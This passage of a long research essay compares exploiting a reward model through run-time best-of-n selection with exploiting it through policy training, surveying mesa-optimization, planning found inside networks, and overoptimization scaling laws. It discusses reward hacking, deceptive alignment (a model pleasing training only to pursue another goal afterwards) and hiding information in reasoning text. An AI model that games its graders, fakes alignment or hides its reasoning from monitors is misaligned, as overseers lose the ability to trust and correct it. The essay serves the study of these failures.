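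Turner later put part of this disagreement down to unclear writing, and clarified that the target was agents whose main aim is a high evaluation, not every agent that contains an evaluator. Turner also argued that the mother has a far smaller task in training value-child, though mistakes in training can still do damage. She has to judge only the situations that come up while he is learning, whereas controlling evaluation-child requires sound judgments about every plan he might ever think of.

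This reply is only partly convincing for reward models. In training, the reward model's judgments matter only for answers the policy actually writes, which are a tiny share of all possible answers. But those answers are not a random sample, because the updates draw the policy toward answers the reward model overrates. Likewise, the mother's mistakes change the child's behavior even if he never thinks about them.

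### Training with unlimited exploration

Another reader asked what happens if developers use extra computing power to generate more training data. Millidge had assumed a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning more computing power usually means more experience. A policy that tried everything would eventually produce the extreme solutions too, and the evaluator would reward them. To prevent this, developers would have to remove the bad cases from the data, which could be as hard as keeping them out of a run-time search.

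Turner had discussed a related point when explaining why we can learn little about real agents from theorems about optimal policies. Some of these theorems assume that the agent tries every action in every situation. A person who learned that way would have to try every drug, however far away it was. A robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Real agents explore selectively, and what they already care about affects what they try.

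This works better for robots than for language models, which can write millions of bad answers in training without coming to any harm. But even language models can't try every answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, and a training run that samples 10 billion of them covers almost none. Training will find errors that are common under the base policy, or that the policy can reach in small steps while the score rises. It will probably miss an isolated error that only one improbable answer would expose.

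The objection therefore holds in the limit, which is a long way off. But it undercuts any claim that training is safe however long it runs, because with each increase in exploration the policy learns some of the evaluator's errors that training would otherwise have missed.

### Specifying values

The critics who argued that any capable agent's plans must be strongly selected for something also asked why training would produce value-child at all. Training might instead produce an "almost-value-child" who values difficult work, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Giving an agent the right values could be as hard as building a grader without errors.

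Turner replied that values don't need to be exact. Turner describes a value as a large collection of learned tendencies that influence decisions in certain situations. Someone who likes candy might have thousands of them, such as reaching for candy when it is in sight or planning a trip to the shop when hungry. Removing one would not stop that person from liking candy. Similarly, one student may care a little more about grades and another about learning, but both can do well at school. But when a grader faces an unlimited search, one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result.

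The critics say this answers the wrong worry. They feared that training would instill a different value, as with the agent that learned to favor pictures of diamonds, rather than the intended value with a small piece missing.

Both sides are partly right, and which one matters more depends on the kind of error. If a reward model's mistakes are unrelated to each other, they will largely cancel out over a training run. But if it consistently scores longer answers higher, every batch pushes the policy toward longer answers. Turner's tolerance for imperfect values is much better justified for unrelated mistakes than for consistent ones.

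### An agent that refines its own concepts

The critics gave another example, in which training succeeds and the AI really values diamonds. The AI finds a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. It runs so many factories that even a 0.001% saving is worthwhile, so it thinks hard about how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. One could describe this as searching for errors in its own concept of a diamond, just as a grader-optimizer searches for errors in its grader.

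Turner answered that such an agent may stumble on a plan that misleads it but wants to avoid such plans, whereas a grader-optimizer wants to find them. An agent that can think about its own thinking would also avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. The critics asked whose standard determines what counts as an error. An agent that is perfectly careful by its own standard may still settle on something its designers would not call a diamond, and it has no particular reason to protect the designers' standard.

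Another participant noted that a person who considers more and stranger plans is more likely to find an excellent one, but also more likely to be taken in by a terrible one. The participant asked whether such a person becomes a grader-optimizer at some point. Turner said no, because the high rating is still a side effect and not the aim.

That answer preserves the definition but doesn't settle the risk. Best-of-n sampling has no aims, yet with enough draws it usually returns the exploit in the three-answer example, simply because it ranks so many options. Turner recognizes this elsewhere in the essays, rejecting a search over all plans for the highest-scoring one as firmly as grader-optimizers. An agent with the right kind of motive is therefore safer only if it also keeps its search narrow. Turner expects a sensible agent to do so for its own reasons, but this is a guess, since nobody had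 built such an agent when Turner wrote.

### What the view predicts

Together, the arguments predict that a policy trained against a reward model and then run alone will show fewer kinds of exploit than a thorough run-time search with the same reward model. The exploits it keeps should mostly be ones that work on many inputs.

The policy's exploits should also be weaker on unfamiliar inputs, because it can only apply what it learned from the evaluator's errors during training, and that may not fit a new input well. A run-time search can keep drawing answers to the new input itself, and the more it draws, the more the evaluator overrates the ones it finds.

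The view's sharpest prediction is about run-time computing power. Suppose a reward model scores one odd answer above all others, on a question that never came up in training, and the policy writes this answer once in a million attempts. If the reward model picks the best of 1,000 answers, the user gets the odd one 0.1% of the time, and with a million answers this rises to 63%. If the policy runs alone, the chance is one in a million, even if it writes a million answers and returns one at random.

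Turner has also predicted that no published result will show ordinary reinforcement learning producing a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The prediction would fail only if the system made that choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself, rather than just finding an unintended solution. A trained policy could therefore exploit evaluators constantly without proving Turner wrong.

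The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that models still game their graders, and that they sometimes ignore instructions not to, even while mentioning those instructions in their written reasoning. This is compatible with the view, which predicts fewer exploits rather than none. The written reasoning is harder to reconcile with the view. Millidge suggested in 2022 that prompting a model to reason step by step draws out a basic form of direct optimization. A model that considers several approaches before answering can use extra computing power even with no evaluator attached. The prediction that extra run-time computing power adds few exploits is therefore much more likely to hold for a policy that answers at once than for one that reasons first.

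## The view that training can put an evaluator inside the policy

The policy's weights may contain a second evaluator that remains when the reward model is removed after training. If training produces a policy that compares options by some internal standard, the policy may keep searching through them after the developers think they have stopped the search.

### Mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this possibility mesa-optimization. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that also searches, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective.

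Whether a system meets the definition depends on how it works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but only its designer did any searching. A policy that reliably writes highly rated answers may likewise do no search. If it does search, its outputs after training depend only on its internal objective and no longer on the reward. This fits Turner's point that a policy need not have reward as its goal, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy has stopped searching.

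Hubinger and colleagues' main reason to expect mesa-optimizers is the variety of situations a policy must handle. Training has to prepare for all of them in advance, while a policy that searches when it runs only has to solve the one it faces. In their simple model, training chooses the strength x of the internal search to maximize

(P − f(x))/N + x

P is the total optimization that training can supply, in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Building a search of strength x uses up f(x) of it, and training spreads the rest over N kinds of situation. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of internal search costs 50. With 10 kinds of situation, training does best to build no search, which gives each situation 100 bits. With 100 kinds, that approach gives each only 10 bits, while spending everything on the search gives each 20. (The numbers are invented.)

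Training also tends to favor simple solutions, and a search can be a compact way to store complicated behavior. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for finding a path, so training might produce the general method even if the network is trained on only one maze. Training a network to predict people could also lead to search, because people pursue goals, and a network that can model their planning might use the same process to choose its own actions.

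Other considerations make an internal evaluator less likely. Developers usually use far more computing power to train a model than to run it once, which favors ready-made rules of thumb over search at run time. Training also changes the weights in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may earn no extra reward, so training may never complete one. Hubinger and colleagues offered all this as theory and wrote that the conditions for mesa-optimization were very poorly understood.

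### Three ways to carry an error

Suppose a reward model overrates recipes with chocolate in them, and a policy trained on its scores now puts chocolate in every recipe, including those it doesn't suit. The policy may have a habit of adding chocolate whenever it is asked for a recipe, without judging whether it helps. It may have a mistaken concept of good food that gives chocolate too much weight. Or it may have a model of the evaluator, which it uses to predict which recipe the reward model would score highest. Turner's grader-optimizers are of this third kind.

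All three policies write the same recipes in training and earn the same reward, so the scores can't distinguish them. The policies should come apart on new kinds of input:

| What the policy learned | It has to recommend a restaurant | A new judge, who hates chocolate, will score its recipe | The reward model has another error, which training never rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Chocolate probably plays no part | Adds chocolate anyway | Does not look for it |
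| Mistaken concept | Favors places that serve a lot of chocolate | Still considers the chocolate version better | Does not look for it, but may find new uses for chocolate |
| Model of the evaluator | Picks whatever the reward model would probably rate highest | Leaves chocolate out, if it models whoever is scoring | May find and exploit it, if its model includes the error |

Extra computing power at run time also affects the three kinds of policy differently. It does little for a policy that has only learned a habit. A policy with a mistaken concept can use it to find more extreme ways of serving chocolate. A policy with a model of the evaluator can use it much as best-of-n would, except that it exploits the errors in its own copy of the reward model. Real policies may well mix all three, and a very broad habit could be hard to tell from a concept.

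### Planning in a box-pushing game

The two more worrying cases depend on whether training can produce an internal search. The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no planner and no model of the rules. It does three rounds of computation before each move and keeps a memory from one move to the next.

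The researchers reasoned that if the agent planned, it might store, for each square, the direction from which it would next step there and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They trained linear probes, very simple classifiers with 160 parameters each, to predict these directions from the network's activity at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one.

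Researchers might be able to read an agent's plan even if the plan has no influence on what the agent does, so Bush and colleagues tried changing it. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probes' signal for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and a signal for the correct direction at the start of the long one. With this change in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels. With signals of similar size from untrained probes, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

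The agent's plans also became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five moves before starting. During training, this extra thinking time began to help it solve more levels at about the stage when its plans became readable. This fits poorly with the view that a policy running alone gains little from more computing power.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), teams of AI research agents received the same question and a trained Sokoban player, but no web access. On average, they recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They were better at reading the plans than at changing them. This is a weak replication because the underlying models' training data may have included the original paper.

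*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Parts of the network's memory are grids that match the board, and a high value on a square means a box there will go in a particular direction. These values trace routes, which the network's weights extend a little at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, so another can form. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Wiping what the 59 route grids had stored from earlier moves lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other grids. Four other separately trained networks had the same mechanism.

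Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. However, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, found that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. It is arguable whether the agent meets Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, because it is hard to point to an explicit objective that ranks whole plans. But the agent clearly builds and revises plans while it runs, and nobody programmed it to. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another game and another type of network, though they leave open whether this would happen in an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment.

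### How much fits in one forward pass

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Millidge accepted that amortized training might create a direct optimizer inside the learned function, but thought that the networks of the time made a powerful one difficult. Millidge argued that search needs many repeated steps and the ability to explore branches. A language model calculates each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers and can't go back and try something else. The Sokoban agent doesn't refute this argument, because its network loops.

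Chess gives a better test. Leela Chess Zero is a very strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network alone chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. They used 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how much its confidence in the correct move fell.

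One important square was where the player's following move would land after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity there in a middle layer typically had an effect equivalent to cutting a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the immediate move, was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A simple probe could also read the later move from the network with 92% accuracy.

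A single pass can therefore include some look-ahead, although this experiment showed only a few moves. Leela's network also learned by imitating the results of tree searches, so it is poor evidence of what training on reward alone would produce. But it is a reason for caution about distillation, because training a network to copy a search may leave some of that search inside it.

A network's internal look-ahead does not always determine what it does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers preferred the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers favored safer play, often over a winning sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these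 puzzles. Something like a habit had overridden a correct calculation, so finding an evaluator inside a policy would not be enough to show that the evaluator determines the policy's actions.

The evidence for language models is thinner. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model must already represent the word "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently, and switching off their internal features for the planned word made them worse at choosing "an". In rhyming couplets, the larger models planned a rhyme in advance but seldom chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it.

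In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in three model families, but changing the information at that point had much effect on the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive and reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. But preparing a rhyme is very different from ranking whole answers. Millidge's reply is fairly well supported for single passes through models of this size. It is less well supported for larger models, because Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size in their tests. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning, since a model then has to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

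### Reasoning in writing

Millidge also noted in passing in 2022 that a search could get around the limit by forming across several passes, if earlier passes wrote down information for later ones to read, as happens when models are given a scratch-pad. Reasoning models now normally work this way.

In a standard language model, the last layer's output can return to the first layer only as a written token. A model with 60 layers can do about 60 steps in sequence before it writes anything, but if it writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the limit rises to about 300,000. Each token carries very little information, less than 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, but a few pages of text can hold several candidate answers and comments on each.

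The chocolate policy could write a recipe, criticize it, write two more and keep the best. It would then be proposing, scoring and selecting without an outside evaluator, and it could search further by writing more recipes. Which errors it can exploit depends on how it compares the drafts. If it picks the dish it predicts will taste best, it can exploit only its own misconceptions about food. If it picks the one it predicts a grader will prefer, it can search for the grader's errors, including ones that training never rewarded. Reinforcement learning can strengthen either kind of reasoning if it leads to high scores, so only experiments on language models and their graders can show which kind the models learn.

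Developers sometimes build this kind of evaluator on purpose, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, where the proof writer grades its own proofs. Written reasoning at least gives people something to check, unlike a search inside the network's activity. However, Millidge pointed out that a model could hide information in its choice of words.

### Errors the evaluator never made

Finding a search inside a policy would not show that the policy has kept the reward model's errors, because the search could have a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for clean floors but learns the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do that is to clean the floor, but in a house with potted plants, the robot vacuums up the soil. The original evaluator would correctly have given no credit for collecting soil, so keeping that evaluator at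 run time might have prevented the problem.

The Sokoban agent has a harmless difference of this kind. It lost 0.1 points for every move in training, but according to Taufeeque and colleagues, its route grids do not record how long a route is. It usually takes the shorter of two routes only because that one connects to the target sooner, and the researchers made it choose the longer one. Leela's missed puzzles are similar, because the network's preference for safety in those positions was its own error. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies the network's training targets, it put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, on average.

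Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect such differences. Working out from scratch what will earn reward takes a lot of computation, so training may instead give a policy simpler aims that usually go along with reward. A policy that learned a simple standard for recipes might keep the reward model's general bias toward chocolate but not its odd score for one strange string of words, which would take up space in the network and rarely increase reward. An internal evaluator would then lack some of the reward model's isolated errors and have some new ones.

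A policy that models its evaluator accurately won't necessarily keep the evaluator's errors either. Hubinger and colleagues describe "deceptive alignment", in which a mesa-optimizer works out what training rewards and does it only to serve some other goal. Once such a policy believed that training was over, it would have no more reason to satisfy the evaluator. It might stop putting chocolate in recipes and start pursuing the other goal, and a test for the reward model's known errors would not detect that goal.

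## What happens when one reward model is used both ways

The most direct way to compare the two arrangements is to use one reward model both to select outputs at run time and to train a policy, then measure how the true score changes in each case. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, and later experiments have often copied their design.

### A reward model in place of human judgment

Measuring true scores is expensive because people would have to rate a huge number of answers. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true ones. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxies score some answers incorrectly by the gold model's standard,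 much as an ordinary reward model scores some answers incorrectly by human standards.

The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000, or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common policy-gradient method. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The PPO-trained policy wrote its answers without any selection, so it was still exploiting the proxy's errors when the proxy was no longer in use. This is a fairly clear answer to the first question of the debate for prompts like those used in training.

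In one of their best-of-n examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge". With n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) and the gold model scored much lower (−0.34 against 0.48). With n = 30,000, the winner described a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Most people would probably prefer the sponge. The gold model also makes mistakes, and the experiment can't measure the harm they cause.

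### The two laws

Gao and colleagues looked for formulas that predict the gold score from d, the square root of the KL distance from the base policy. They set the base policy's average score to 0. The coefficients α and β are positive and depend on the proxy and the method.

| | Best-of-n | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
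| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For training, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1.

Suppose, using invented values, that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. It falls back to the base policy's level at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws. Sampling therefore takes too much compute for best-of-n to go that far wrong by accident. Training has no such limit, since each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

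The best-of-n law is well supported. The researchers chose it using results up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000. The training law is rougher. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training, and the researchers chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Gao and colleagues also interpret the coefficients, associating α with noise in the proxy score and β with answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing an answer that scores one point higher on the proxy then gains half a point of gold on average. Such noise makes optimization less efficient but can't make the gold score fall, so the fall must have another cause. They attribute it mainly to the unfamiliar answers, where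 the link between the two scores weakens.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β under both methods. In training, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, so a larger proxy did not improve the early gains much but moved the peak further out and higher. The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started out better. It peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

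The training law also gives a rough estimate of how much replacing the reward model would help. If developers replace it k times, and each round covers a distance of d/k, the formula gives d(α − β log d + β log k). The added β log k term grows slowly with k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

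### Why the distances can't be compared

At the same KL distance, training had less effect on the gold score than best-of-n, both in raising it and in lowering it. This does not show that training is gentler, because training also changes things unrelated to the score, while best-of-n changes the output distribution only by favoring high-scoring answers. If a policy drifted into opening every answer with a particular greeting, for example, its KL distance could grow by several nats while both scores stayed the same. A small change in the right place can also have large effects. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL distance to compare methods, though it works well for comparing runs of one method.

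The proxy score is a better basis for comparing training with best-of-n, because both methods are meant to raise it. The two gold curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Early on, though, training needs a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n. Later, training overtakes best-of-n and peaks at a higher gold score.

A reader of Millidge's essay on direct and amortized optimization took the two laws as evidence that the two kinds of optimization behave differently, at least on familiar inputs, which is partly right. The choice of measure can't explain why one curve peaks higher. But the formulas only describe the curves and don't show that amortization causes the difference. Both curves fall after peaking, so neither supports the idea that training avoids the problem.

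Gao and colleagues also warned that their GPT-3-series policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws might break down for models that could. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about policies that reason about their grader.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Most of these training runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given distance but not a measurably higher gold score, so the gap between the two scores was larger. The penalty only made the policy converge sooner, so it affected the gold score as stopping the training early would.

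In this setup, a penalty could keep a policy from going past the peak but could not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Even their runs without a penalty had some restraint, because PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version.

### When run-time selection passes a peak

If a reward model ranks every answer correctly, more draws can only help, so a peak is not inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues looked for the conditions under which increasing n in best-of-n must first help and then harm.

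They ask how the true score changes as an answer's place in the proxy ranking goes from 0 to 1. If it rises at the bottom (the reward model correctly ranks terrible answers lowest) and falls at the top (the answers it scores highest are worse than those just below them), the average true score first rises and then falls as n grows. If the true score falls at the bottom and rises at the top, a little selection hurts but a lot helps, which they call "reward grokking". If it rises at both ends, more selection always helps, and if it falls at both ends, selection always hurts.

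Their theorem states that the average true score has at most one turning point for any bounded true score. That is too general. Suppose 90% of answers are poor, 9.9% are good, 0.1% are exploits and one in a million is excellent, and the reward model ranks them in that order. Good and excellent answers are worth 1 and the others 0. The average true score is about 0.1 with one draw, 0.93 with 30, 0.01 with 10,000 and almost 1 with 10 million, so it turns twice. The gold score of the winning answer to the sponge question also fell and then recovered. The theorem does hold if the true score itself turns only once along the ranking, which is a reasonable simplification for an average over many prompts. (Even then the peak may lie below n = 1, in which case any selection does harm.)

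With a single peak, the best n is easy to find. Raising n slightly makes an answer more likely to win only if it ranks above the exp(−1/n) quantile, which is the top 6% at n = 16. At the best n, the answers that gain probability are worth as much, on average, as the answers that lose it. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, solves for this n. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores have to be collected only once, perhaps from a model too expensive to run on every request.

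In an artificial test, they reversed the relationship between proxy and true scores for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From around 50 draws onward, a tuned version of soft best-of-n, which does not always take the top answer, got about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. They also tested small reward models trained on a larger one's choices, much as Gao and colleagues did, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs. Where stronger selection pushed true reward past its peak and into decline, tuning recovered the peak. If a proxy disagrees with the true score throughout, the best setting is not to select at all.

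Other remedies also limit the search. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that plain best-of-n, with the right n, is as good as any method at producing answers that beat a rival's. It then adds a penalty for answers that the base policy rarely writes, so that a larger n no longer makes the results worse. Combining several reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, according to the review of earlier work in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

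The same problem occurs in robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a verifier scored a robot's candidate actions for safety and for progress on the task. The more candidates it scored, the more likely the selected action was to be one it had scored too highly. Soft selection helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and progress under every kind of verifier error.

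### Selection behind a safety filter

Many products screen candidate answers with a safety model before the reward model ranks them. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied the case where both models are imperfect. The safety model lets some unsafe answers through, and the reward model may then rank them above safe ones.

Suppose 1% of the base policy's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The user then gets an unsafe answer 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of the time with 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unsafe answer can approach certainty as the number of draws grows, even when the filter and the scoring model both have arbitrarily small average errors. This happens if unsafe answers are common enough among the very highest scores. In their experiments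 with language models, the chance rose mainly because unsafe answers outranked every safe candidate, and less because more unsafe answers passed the filter.

They also prove a limit on the damage. Take the base policy's answers that pass the filter, and suppose a fraction κ of these are unsafe. Let C be the average, over the answers actually returned, of how many times more probable each has become. The chance of an unsafe answer is then at most

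κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

If κ is 1% and C is 2, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most about 11%, however many candidates the system draws. The bound does not depend on how the final distribution was produced, so it also covers a trained policy that stays this close to the filtered base policy. However, a trained policy running without the filter would have to avoid the rejected answers by itself. Staying close also limits only how much optimization multiplies the filter's mistakes. With no optimization (C = 1), 1% of the answers are still unsafe.

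### A good judge may be a poor trainer

Run-time selection and training use a reward model differently, so the best reward model for one may not be the best for the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can train a policy less well than one that makes mistakes.

The policy-gradient formula helps explain why. A reward model might put three answers in the right order but score them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Best-of-n would still pick the best one. In training, the advantages would be about a thousandth of a point, so the policy would barely move unless the training code rescaled the scores. A reward model that ranks two of the answers in the wrong order but scores good answers well above bad ones may improve the policy more in the same number of updates.

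In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar split in practice in a larger experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to judge which of two short stories was better. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. As in Gao and colleagues' design, a larger model supplied the gold standard, in this case one with 32 billion parameters trained on Reddit votes. The researchers then used the judges to train policies with online direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and an update raises the chosen story's probability relative to the other's.

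The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but the policies trained on their judgments were usually worse. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. The average difference was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons in three. Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those trained by verdict-only judges. One policy trained by a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters climbed to 803 and then dropped to 501. When the same underlying model was used as a judge without being trained for it, the resulting policy was at 542 by then.

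Training a judge for longer could also make it worse for training policies. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time partway through its training and 82.3% later, but training against the earlier version produced a better policy.

These results depend heavily on the gold model, which was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it picked the story from a verdict-only policy 42 times, barely better than chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy had the same opening line. It seems quite possible that some policies had learned to exploit the gold model as well as the judge. The peaks and declines are easier to believe than the ranking of the two kinds of judge. The study also did not include best-of-n, so it can't show whether the more accurate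 judges would have been better at run time.

The researchers varied the strength of the penalty that ties the policy to its starting point. Weaker penalties led to better stories by the gold standard, with the peak rating rising from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest. This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty works like early stopping. If these fairly short runs ended before the ratings would have started to fall, a weaker penalty would have let the policy improve more in the same time.

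The link between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness seems stronger at run time, though it does not always appear. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, found a correlation of 0.87 between models' scores on the tests and their performance at best-of-n selection. But in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that, among their own reward models for images and text, a model's benchmark rank did not predict its rank at picking the best of 16 answers.

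Retraining the reward model on the policy's own candidate answers, labeled by automatic checks, improved selection. Selecting with the retrained model reduced invented details in image captions by 5.1 points on a standard measure, even though it scored lower than the original on every reward benchmark. An evaluator used for selection has to distinguish between the answers that one particular policy produces, and a general benchmark may contain few answers like them.

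### Value functions in offline reinforcement learning

Robotics researchers have compared the two uses more often than language-model researchers have, though usually for a different reason. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior, such as logs of a robot's movements, and can't try new actions during training. Many methods first learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. This function is an evaluator with exploitable errors, because it can overrate actions missing from the record.

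In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained value functions first and then used each in three ways. In the run-time method, a policy trained to imitate the data proposed several actions, and the agent took the one with the highest value. One training method used a policy gradient to raise the value of the policy's actions, with a second term that kept them close to the data. The other only imitated recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values.

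Policy-gradient training scored higher than run-time selection in 13 of 16 combinations of task and value function, tied in two and lost in one, across 15,488 runs in all. On a simulated walking robot with very mixed data, it scored 193 against 125. Its one loss was on a large maze, where it scored 17 against 24. Training by weighted imitation lost to run-time selection more often than it won. So the result depended both on whether the evaluator was used in training or at run time and on how the training used it.

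Park and colleagues suggest that policy gradients do well because they can climb the value function and move somewhat beyond the recorded actions. Run-time selection can only choose among the actions that the imitating policy proposes. Climbing the value function also lets training find an evaluator's errors. Here it mostly helped, but the researchers had tuned the strength of the imitation term and the number of candidates separately for every setting. This tuning keeps each method near its best performance, so the scores don't show how badly either would do with a weaker imitation term or more candidates.

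*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) later found the opposite. It compared policies trained with a value function to a policy that only imitated the data and had its proposals ranked at run time. On 30 simulated robot tasks with IQL, a common type of value function, the average success rate was 47.89% with value-function training and 68.49% with run-time ranking.

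They argue that training sets off a loop in which the value function overrates an unusual action, the policy takes it more often, and no new experience corrects the mistake. To check this, they marked out the region containing 95% of the imitating policy's actions. After training, 31.3% of one policy's actions and 16.8% of another's fell outside it, compared with 6.8% for a policy trained only to imitate. The value function also tended to rate the extra actions highly.

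The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Lin and colleagues also tested a different value function, whose standard version trains its policy by policy gradient. Averaging their results over the six environments gives about 51% for that trained policy and 57% for run-time ranking, and most of the difference comes from a single puzzle. Run-time ranking therefore did much better than one way of training but only slightly better than another.

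On that puzzle, in which a simulated robot arm presses buttons, the researchers also tried ranking the trained policy's own proposals. These are the success rates, in percent, with an IQL value function:

| Candidates per step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with the value function | 32.0 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Policy that only imitates | 0.0 | 32.0 | 64.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 76.4 |

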